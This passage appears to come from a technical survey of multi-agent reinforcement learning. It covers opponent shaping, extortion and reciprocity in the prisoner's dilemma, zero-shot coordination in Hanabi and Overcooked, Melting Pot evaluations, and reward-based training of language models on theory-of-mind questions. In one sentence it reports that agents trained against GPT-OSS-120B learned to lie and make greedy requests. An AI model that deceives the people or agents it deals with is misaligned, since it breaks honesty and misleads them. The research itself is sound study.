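Suppose the learner makes a concession that loses it 0.5 and gains the co-player 1.5, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the learner's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, S(t) is 1.8 and the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 1.93. Training then makes the concession more likely, even though the learner lost by it. If the earlier advantage was −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.93, and training strongly discourages the same concession. The learner therefore learns to help a co-player after things have gone well and to withhold help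 after they have gone badly, which in the prisoner's dilemma is close to tit-for-tat. It does this without estimating what the co-player believes or intends.

Duque and colleagues proved that the new term is zero when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb a stable cooperative outcome. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term would not move players away from it, so it has to take effect while their behaviour still varies.

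They also tested the method in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game similar to Harvest in which agents see raw pixels. With β = 0.5, most runs ended with agents eating apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes and fired at intruders. With β = 2, they left some apples on every bush. The bush-guarding version did best in the official test, where five copies of an agent play with two exploiters. It scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative, although the 1.63 came from the best of ten trained agents.

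With several co-players, the formula replaces A₂(t) with the sum of their advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this version to investment policy. The sum makes retaliation less precise because S(t) does not record which co-player caused a loss. The extra term can therefore discourage an agent from helping co-players that cooperated.

### Reciprocity in language models

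Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in their three games, using eight random seeds per game. In half of the training games, the agent played an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. The prisoner's dilemma agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected, which works out at 0.9 points per round instead of 1.

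The average points per round in the other two games were:

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator against greedy agent | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy agent | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
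| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

The 127.5 follows from the game's rules. The cooperators and greedy agents in Split No-Comm followed fixed rules, while those in Trust-and-Split were trained with summed and separate rewards.

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and got well over half of the possible gain from cooperating with each other. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, who never retaliate. So the method produces conditional cooperation rather than general concern for others' welfare.

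These averages include both successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, much closer to the maximum. Including the failed runs also makes the method look more robust against greedy opponents than the successful runs alone would, because a greedy agent concedes little.

To see how a learning opponent would respond, the researchers used ordinary GRPO to train new agents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B had produced lies and greedy requests, so the difference came from how the opponent responded. The formula for repeated games predicts this, since a co-player that retaliates has a high *d*. However, the Advantage Alignment agents had stopped learning, and the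 experiment does not rule out that an opponent trained in another way could find a weakness in them.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games. There the model has to judge what counts as a concession and, in Trust-and-Split, whether its partner lied. The researchers also removed parts of the training method, using three seeds for each version. The scores are for agents playing with each other:

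| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Training agents against earlier versions of themselves was essential in Split No-Comm but not enough by itself. However, training with a more varied pool of co-players can produce cooperation without an Advantage Alignment term. If the term's weight, β, is too small, agents become greedy. If β is too large, they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

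The method failed when Piche and colleagues used the same settings to train Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down, and the model's output became malformed. The researchers had not tuned the settings for that model, so this may be a stability problem that tuning could fix.

A more basic limitation is that training requires A₂(t), which the trainer calculates from the co-player's rewards. This is a smaller requirement than access to the co-player's parameters, which LOLA needs, and it is easy to meet in self-play, where one developer runs both sides. Once trained, the agent acts only on what it can see in the game. But a company could not use the method as it stands to train its agent directly against a competitor's unless the competitor disclosed its agent's rewards.

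## Learning to cooperate by facing varied players

Advantage Alignment works only if the trainer knows the co-player's rewards. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did not need them in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents, built at Google, learned through naive training, which usually ends in defection, but cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the researchers changed the players that the agents trained against.

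### The training pool

Each game lasts 100 rounds. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player therefore gains 1 point per round if both cooperate, and nothing if both defect.

An agent plays half of its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faces a fixed strategy that never learns. Five numbers define such a strategy, and the researchers draw each at random between 0 and 1. For example:

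| Situation | Probability that the fixed strategy cooperates |
|---|---|
| First round | 0.6 |
| Both players have just cooperated | 0.9 |
| Only the fixed strategy has just cooperated | 0.2 |
| Only the agent has just cooperated | 0.7 |
| Both players have just defected | 0.1 |

The agent's best reply depends on the other player's probabilities of cooperating. In a simple case, the other player looks only at the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability *x* if the agent cooperated and *y* if it defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 point now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(x − y), so it is worthwhile only if *x* exceeds *y* by more than a half. This happens one time in eight when *x* and *y* are random. Otherwise the agent should always defect, but it can only find out which kind of player it faces by playing.

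The agent receives no label identifying its co-player, or even indicating whether the co-player is a learner. The agent's network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, with 128 hidden units. It takes in the whole history of the game, so the agent can act differently in round 50 than in round 1 without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, and here the agent uses its co-player's moves to work out how that player behaves.

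Learning agents trained in this pool came to cooperate with each other. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds and saw cooperation emerge under two quite different learning algorithms.

### Two ways of learning from reward

Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is a standard RL method. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate V(h) of the reward still to come after history *h*. In the simplest form, the advantage of an action is

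A = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

where *r* is the reward it earned and *h′* is the history one round later.

Weis and colleagues introduced the other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). Its network learns to predict how games unfold, including the agent's own actions. Before acting, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and averages the simulated rewards to get a value Q. It then chooses an action with probability

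π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(βQ(h, a))

where *p* is the network's prediction of what the agent would do anyway, and β sets how far the expected reward can shift it. The researchers used β = 0.01, so each shift is small. If the network gives both actions a probability of 0.5 and the simulations give a Q of 12 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, the agent cooperates with probability 0.525.

The agent plays 20,000 games in this way, and the researchers then retrain the network from scratch on these and all earlier games. The network learns to predict the slightly improved behaviour, and the next improvement starts from that behaviour. Training has 30 such phases. Before the first, the network learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

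PPI thus gives the agent an explicit model of its co-player, learned by predicting games, with no separate component for beliefs or goals. It is a practical version of a theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings and can therefore reason about others that run similar algorithms. Weis and colleagues proved that if training settles at a point where the network's predictions are perfect, each agent's policy is consistent with a best reply to what its network predicts. However, the predictions only have to be right about situations that actually arise, so two agents that always defect, and expect defection whatever they do, also meet this condition. The theory therefore does not explain why PPI agents cooperate.

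### How extortion works

The researchers base their explanation on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines an extorter as a player that ensures its surplus, the amount it earns above the payoff for mutual defection, exceeds the co-player's by a fixed percentage.

Suppose a player always defects after the co-player has defected, and cooperates four times in five after the co-player has cooperated. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction *c* of the rounds, the extorter cooperates in 0.8*c* of them. Over a long game, their average rewards are:

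co-player: 2 × 0.8c − c = 0.6c

extorter: 2c − 0.8c = 1.2c

The extorter earns twice as much as the co-player, whatever the co-player does. Yet the co-player does best by always cooperating, because it then earns 0.6 points per round instead of 0. The extorter then earns 1.2, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation. If the extorter returned every act of cooperation instead of four in five, the two would earn the same, and the strategy would be tit-for-tat.

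Extortion works only on a co-player that adapts, since one that always defects gives the extorter nothing. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people adapted by learning to cooperate with extortionate computer programs, and more than half of these programs had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the human players knew they faced a computer.

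Two extorters do badly together. If both of the players above follow the same rule and start by cooperating, the probability that each cooperates falls by a fifth every round, to about 11% after ten rounds. But each could gain by cooperating more. Cooperating one extra time loses a player 1 point, but the other player returns it four times in five, for an average gain of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Reward therefore pushes both towards cooperation, as long as each keeps responding to the other's moves. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reached the related conclusion that, in evolving populations, extortion cannot be the final outcome but can help cooperation emerge.

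### Learners that change between games

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had already found this path from extortion to cooperation, but in a more complicated set-up. Their "learning-aware" agents played a series of games against naive learners, which updated their weights after each batch of games. The learning-aware agents remembered earlier games, so they could learn how their behaviour changed the naive learners, and they learned to extort these opponents. When two of these extorters trained against each other, they began to cooperate.

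Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with short-sighted learners also reached cooperation, even when the learning-aware agents began by always defecting. When every agent in the group was learning-aware, they all kept defecting. Short-sighted learners respond to incentives, which gives learning-aware agents a reason to stop defecting. Without a short-sighted learner in the group, learning-aware agents never discover that their behaviour can change a co-player's.

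Ordinary RL works poorly in this set-up because the games are batched. If a naive learner updates on *B* games at once, an action in one game contributes only about 1/*B* of the update, but the update affects all the later games. Meulemans and colleagues therefore derived a learning rule, COALA-PG, that balances rewards in the current game against those in later ones. The same network trained with an older rule, M-FOS, ended up defecting.

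Weis and colleagues proposed that a player that adapts during a game can replace the naive learner. Its adaptation affects the rewards in that same game, which ordinary RL already takes into account. Each of their agents therefore adapts within a game, so others can extort it, and updates its weights over many games, so it can learn to extort them.

### Evidence for each step

To check that variety teaches agents to adapt, the researchers trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies, then tested it against specific ones. During the game, it quickly switched to the best response to each strategy without being told which one it faced.

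They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this by drawing it into unequal cooperation. The new agent earned about 0.9 points per round, less than it would have earned from full mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent earned. When the researchers repeated the experiment with A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25, but its behaviour was irregular, and they suspect it had found a complicated way to exploit that particular network. The A2C result shows that an adaptive player can be exploited, but it is weaker evidence for the regular kind of extortion in the example above.

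Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. With PPI, each agent drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and weight updates then reinforced this over many games. The A2C agents also began to cooperate more, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

A2C agents did converge to cooperation in the full pool. The fixed strategies may have helped to stabilise them, since an agent that faces these strategies in half its games has to keep responding to what its co-player does. Games from early in training fit this explanation. The learning agents began by trying to extort each other, and both became more cooperative as the game went on. Once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not reward cooperation, they mostly defected against it.

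### What happens when agents know their co-player

Two further experiments each removed one part of the training. In one, the agents were told at the start of every game whom they faced, through either the complete set of probabilities for a fixed strategy or a row of zeros for another learner. They had more information than the original agents but ended in mutual defection.

An agent with this information can choose its reply to a fixed strategy before the first move, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game. It can also learn a separate policy for playing against other learners. If neither learner adapts, neither can gain by extorting the other, and both return to the situation of naive RL.

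The other experiment removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only with one other learner. This also led to mutual defection. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the games used to prepare the network with random sequences of actions, so the missing strategies alone may not explain its failure. But A2C, which has no such preparation, failed too.

These results show that neither a network with memory nor meeting varied players is enough. The agents trained without fixed-strategy co-players had the same memory, and the agents that knew their co-players met the same variety. As with perspective taking, the agents learned to infer who they were playing only when their reward depended on it.

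The experiments are less decisive about the role of extortion. Some of the fixed strategies reward cooperation, and an agent that cannot tell a learner from one of these might therefore cooperate with the learner too. Revealing identities or removing the fixed strategies would stop that. The attempts at extortion early in training are evidence for the researchers' account, but both processes could be at work.

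### Larger games and other kinds of variety

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has two players, two actions and the same payoffs in every round. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) point out that even small changes to such a game's payoffs, noise or number of actions can call for a different strategy. Most human interactions also vary from one occasion to the next.

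Relying on a pool of fixed strategies is another limitation. Five numbers are enough to describe any strategy that depends only on the previous round, so a researcher can sample these strategies evenly, but nothing comparable exists for a negotiation in words. The choice of strategies also matters. If they all ignored what the agent did, its best reply would always be to defect, and it would have no reason to work out which one it faced. Piche and colleagues' language models played against earlier versions of themselves, which may have been too similar or too greedy to give the models a reason to adapt.

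Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which already adapt to their context and learn from very diverse data. But Piche and colleagues observed greedy play, which shows that a general ability to learn in context is not enough to make models cooperate when they train only with copies of themselves.

The best evidence from a larger game comes from COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues' earlier method. They tested it in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. Apples grow in one column, and dirt collects in another. With no dirt, a new apple appears at every step if there is room, but with three dirty squares none appear. A player can clean, pick apples or "zap" the other player, which usually freezes it for five steps. Agents trained with COALA-PG against both naive and learning-aware players earned more with each other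 than agents trained with older methods did. They also shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less.

This result still depends on explicit naive learners and a special learning rule, and it covers only two players. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning in response to one player's laziness reduces the apples for everyone, which makes it harder for an individual to learn that its own behaviour caused the loss.

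Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) could only partly reproduce the earlier method, COALA-PG, which gives some reason for caution. No code had been released, so for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* they rebuilt it from its description. Their version learned to extort naive learners even faster than the original, but in the mixed group it scored 0.035 on a measure of recovered cooperation, where they had set 0.5 as a pass. An error in the reconstruction could explain this, and they did not test Weis and colleagues' method. But both studies depend on the step they could not reproduce, from extortion to cooperation in a mixed group.

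Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, instead uses a varied pool to train one network to produce another network's learning rule. The pool consists of copies of the agent (40%), naive learners (40%), and players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect (10% each). Later training adds opponents designed to exploit the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up cooperating with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated with them in only 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds.

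When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of the two players' rewards. This is equivalent to rewarding the group's total, which produces cooperation without any extortion. So although DUOS appears to show the same combination of extortion and cooperation, its cooperation has a simpler cause, and the result does not confirm that separately rewarded agents will cooperate.

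In the same study, two extorters that had never trained against each other scored poorly when paired. M-FOS and another method, SHAPER, trained only against naive learners. Lee and colleagues then paired them in Chicken, a game in which each player gets 3 points if both swerve and nothing if neither does. Both agents almost always refused to swerve and averaged only 0.06 and 0.26 points per round. Two extorters become cooperative only if they can keep learning from playing each other.

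Variety can also help without any inference about the co-player. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in learning speed can determine whether a population of naive learners ends in unconditional defection or in stable, almost complete cooperation. Weis and colleagues gave all their learners the same design and tested them only with fixed strategies and with agents from similar training. It is still unknown how well those learners would cooperate with a person or with a different kind of learner.

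## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners

Agents can fail to work together even when they all share one reward and so can't gain by exploiting each other. They also need to follow the same convention. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if they have different habits. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to coordinate with a partner it never met in training, without any further training.

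### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. Choosing the same lever scores 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth, while choosing different levers scores nothing.

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. If chance makes both copies slightly more likely to pull lever 4, each gains by pulling it more often, until both always pull it and earn 1 point. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on lever 7. When agents from different pairs meet, their levers match about one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points.

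Two strangers would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both pick out without agreeing beforehand. Self-play never settles on it, because a pair that trains together can always get 1. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever succeeds with any partner who also looks for a choice a stranger could make, but it earns nothing with a self-play agent that always pulls lever 4.

### Using the game's symmetries

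Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes self-play so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected return when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play maximises J(π, π), while Other-Play maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In practice, each player sees its own random relabelling in every training episode. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" now matches its copy only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its identity under every relabelling, so reward leads the agent to choose it. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 in training and failed with strangers. Hu and colleagues also proved that if one player's designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better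 than to use it too.

Other-Play was then tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build a stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Partners can also give a hint a private meaning, such as "discard your oldest card", and agents trained by self-play invent many such codes. Swapping the colours does not change how the game works, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player.

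The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs. Their average scores were:

| Training method | With their own training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced performance with a familiar partner and greatly improved play with strangers. Training the network to predict whether each of its cards was playable also did both, because it encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints.

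Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. They lost all three lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The study was small and tested only one bot of each kind. But the self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good score with other AI agents does not guarantee a good score with people.

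Other-Play needs someone to specify the game's symmetries, and it does not eliminate all arbitrary codes. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that survives any shuffling of colours. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) used k-level reasoning, which does not require known symmetries. Each level learns the best response to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, and noted that it must fail in the lever game. If the lowest level pulls levers at random, any 1-point lever earns an average of 0.1 and the distinct one only 0.09, so the next level picks an arbitrary 1-point lever. Yet Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results in Hanabi by training all the levels at the same time.

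### Training with a varied pool

Most research on coordinating with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks block each other unless they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which introduced this environment, found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse when paired with a network trained to imitate people.

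Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept human data out of training and varied the partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, from different random starting weights. Save each one before training, when it earns about half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them.

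Partners from separate training runs follow different conventions, and the saved versions from each run differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them, as agents did to the fixed strategies in the mixed pools for the prisoner's dilemma.

The early versions turned out to be essential. The average number of soups per episode was:

| Test partner | Full pool | Fully trained partners only |
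|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An untrained partner acts almost at random, so the agent must have made most of those 8.6 soups by itself. An agent that had trained only with experts apparently depended on its partner to do its share. Training with the pool is therefore partly a way to learn to carry on without help. This matters with people, who spent much of the game standing still. More partners also helped, up to a point. When paired with the imitation of human players, the agent scored 8.4 soups with 4 self-play agents in the pool, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

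In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds. They delivered significantly more soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a population, or agents trained with a model that imitated human players. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents, though only narrowly over those trained with the human-imitating model.

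All the partners in this pool had learned to deliver as many soups as possible, but a person may have a favourite recipe or way of working. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) therefore added kitchens with both onions and tomatoes, where cooks who fail to coordinate may make a mixed soup that earns nothing.

### Training in many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play agents also learn only one kitchen at a time. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the kitchen instead of the partner. A program generates a new kitchen for each episode by taking the walls of one of five standard kitchens and placing the pots, ingredients, plates, delivery points and cooks at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts and checks that each is solvable. An agent trains in these kitchens by ordinary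 self-play for 3 billion steps.

The researchers tested agents with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. E3T is a leading method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict them. The single-kitchen agents had learned routines such as going to the third square from the left and pressing a button, which were useless once the pot moved. Cross-environment agents could still cook, and they also outscored the single-kitchen agents with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, even though they had never trained in those kitchens.

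Eighty people then played in two of these standard kitchens. They did better with cross-environment agents, which had never seen the kitchens, than with Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in them. They did best with E3T agents, which were also trained there, but rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive and less frustrating. The cross-environment agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which can lower the score if the person is playing badly.

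It is less obvious why training in new kitchens should prepare an agent for new partners. Changing the layout makes conventions tied to particular squares useless, but both players still see the same kitchen and could agree on an arbitrary rule that works in every kitchen. In the lever game, for example, two copies of an agent could agree on "the leftmost lever that pays 1" even if the levers changed places every time. Other-Play rules this out by giving each player a different relabelling, but Cross-Environment Cooperation has no such safeguard. Even so, its agents also did well in Overcooked with partners trained by other methods. In one kitchen, a cross-environment agent could work both with an agent that always circulated clockwise and with one that always went anticlockwise, though these two struggled with each other.

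Varying the partners as well as the kitchens did not help in the one combination tested. Adding E3T's random partner actions to cross-environment training lowered the agents' score in the standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2. Jha and colleagues think this version needed a larger network and more training.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar players in a much wider range of games. It has more than 50 games, including cooking games and social dilemmas such as Commons Harvest, and more than 250 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of players prepared in advance. Researchers can train their agents in the game, but the agents meet the background players only in the test. The score is the average return of the agents being tested, called the focal population. Advantage Alignment's test against two exploiters in Commons Harvest had this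 form.

An agent can score highly because the background players do the work. In one cooking scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents that acted at random scored 198.6, evidently because the background players did the cooking. The six kinds of trained agent scored between 125.0 and 211.7. With different background players in the same kitchen, none of the six scored above 0.3, although an agent trained specifically for that scenario reached 34.0. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) more than doubled the size of the test suite and described it as far from solved.

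*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a 2023 contest that tested how well agents could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 held-out scenarios. Scores were scaled so that 0 matched the worst earlier baseline and 1 matched the best. The entries averaged about 1.2, but the winner was a hand-written policy tailored to each game.

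Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined whether good scores reflected cooperative ability. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it called for, and the analysis used seven of them, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry, the researchers estimated a value θⱼ for each ability *j* and a "base chance" ρ of doing well where an ability was not needed. The expected score is a product of seven factors:

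expected score = Πⱼ (θⱼ if the scenario needs ability *j*, otherwise ρ)

Suppose one entry has ρ = 0.95 and a value of 0.3 for following conventions, while another has ρ = 0.90 and a value of 0.5. In a scenario that needs only the ability to follow conventions, the first entry scores 0.95⁶ × 0.3 = 0.22 and the second scores 0.27. In a scenario that needs none of the seven abilities, they score 0.70 and 0.48. If half the scenarios are of each kind, the first entry wins with an average of 0.46 to 0.37, even though it is worse at following conventions.

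The contest results followed this pattern. The top entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are uncertain because few scenarios called for some of the abilities, and the labels predicted several entries' scores poorly. They are still a good reason not to treat a high overall score as evidence of social skill. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same principle of held-out scenarios to language-model agents.

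### Inferring a partner's intentions

An agent trained with a large pool of partners may learn one compromise policy that works tolerably with all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. After each of the 16 rounds, he sees the right answer. Alice could be using any of 24 one-to-one codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A random guess scores ¼ − ¾ = −½ on average, so Bob should pass until he has worked out the code. As the pool of Alices grew, a single RL agent playing Bob increasingly failed to adapt to them.

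In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues instead train several specialists, and their agent chooses between them during play. They first train ten partners, giving each random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, so that the partners develop different habits. They then group partners that play well with each other and train one specialist by RL for each group. They also train a network for each group to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, and a general network on all the groups. These networks learn only from behaviour, unlike ToM2Vec, which learns from a partner's written reasoning. At each step, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to those of the general network.

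With simulated partners from outside the pool, this method matched or beat a single agent trained on the whole pool in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players had a restricted view. Its advantage in the hardest kitchen grew as the researchers enlarged the pool from 5 to 75 partners. They did not test it with people.

The agent mainly needs to recognise a type of partner, although its networks predict what the researchers call intentions. Replacing the 44 high-level actions with the six basic moves and button presses reduced performance only slightly. The method also did better when it used more of the partner's past behaviour, as expected when partners keep the same strategy throughout, but a partner that changed its plan halfway through would be a harder test.

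On present evidence, agents trained by reward in Overcooked coordinate with strangers mostly because they have trained with enough kinds of partner or in enough kinds of kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play improved with each increase in partner variety until its training pool covered most of what the test partners did, and its agents failed completely when the kitchen changed. Some agents adapt during an episode. For example, Jha and colleagues' agents could not learn without memory, which is consistent with their using it to track a partner. But an agent can adjust to a partner's behaviour without modelling what the partner knows or wants.

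Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to infer how deeply a partner reasons by prompting an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with no RL. In their simplest game, two players each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. An agent that expects its partner to repeat A switches to B, so two such agents keep switching together and never score. An agent that reasons one level deeper expects its partner to switch and stays with A, so two of these never score either. A pair with one agent of each kind scores the maximum of 75.

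The adaptive agent considers three depths of reasoning and acts on whichever has predicted its partner best so far. It scored 70 to 75 with partners of any fixed depth, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both kept changing their predictions at the same time. A version that chose among the three depths at random, favouring those that had predicted better, averaged 68 with a copy of itself.

Mu and colleagues also paired their adaptive agents with an RL agent in Overcooked. The adaptive agents usually predicted the RL agent best when they assumed it did not reason about its partner, and the researchers concluded that it had no genuine theory of mind. This is weak evidence, because agents at the lowest and highest of the three reasoning depths often act identically. In any case, the RL agent coordinated about as well as the adaptive ones, averaging 49.1 steps to finish the task across a range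 of partners, compared with 48.1 and 49.2 for the two adaptive versions.

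## Rewarding language models for correct answers about beliefs

An agent in Overcooked earns reward for delivering soup, so researchers have to infer from its play whether it understands its partner. A language model can instead earn reward for correctly answering a question about what a character in a story believes. Like the food game on the grid, this training rewards the social judgement itself, so it is a weak test of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. Researchers have asked the narrower question of whether it teaches a model to reason about beliefs in general or only to answer the kind of question it was trained on.

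### A story, a question and a reward

The questions come from datasets that researchers built to test language models. For one of them, Hi-ToM, He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, wrote a program that fills a story template with random rooms, objects, containers and characters. Five characters enter a room that contains an object. They leave one at a time, and each may first move the object to another container. In a shortened version of one of their stories, a pear starts in a red chest:

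| Order of leaving | What the character does first | Where the pear is then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emma | Moves the pear | Blue suitcase |
| 2. Charlotte | Nothing | Blue suitcase |
| 3. Benjamin | Nothing | Blue suitcase |
| 4. Aiden | Moves the pear | Blue crate |
| 5. Isabella | Moves the pear | Red chest |

"Where does Aiden think the pear is?" is a first-order question, and the answer is the blue crate. "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks the pear is?" is second-order. Isabella was still in the room when Aiden left, so she knows he last saw the pear in the blue crate, and the answer is again the blue crate. A fourth-order question nests the beliefs of four characters in this way. The model chooses from 15 options, so a random guess is right 6.7% of the time. Some stories repeat the game for two or three rounds, and in half of them characters also make misleading claims about where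 things are. In 2023, GPT-4 answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

In training, the model is prompted to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. A short program checks the markers and compares the answer with the correct one. This is a verifiable reward, because a fixed rule computes it. The program does not evaluate the reasoning, so a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the reasoning is sound.

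### How GRPO uses the reward

Most of these studies train with GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, often eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the others in the group to get the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

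The advantage of attempt *i*, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

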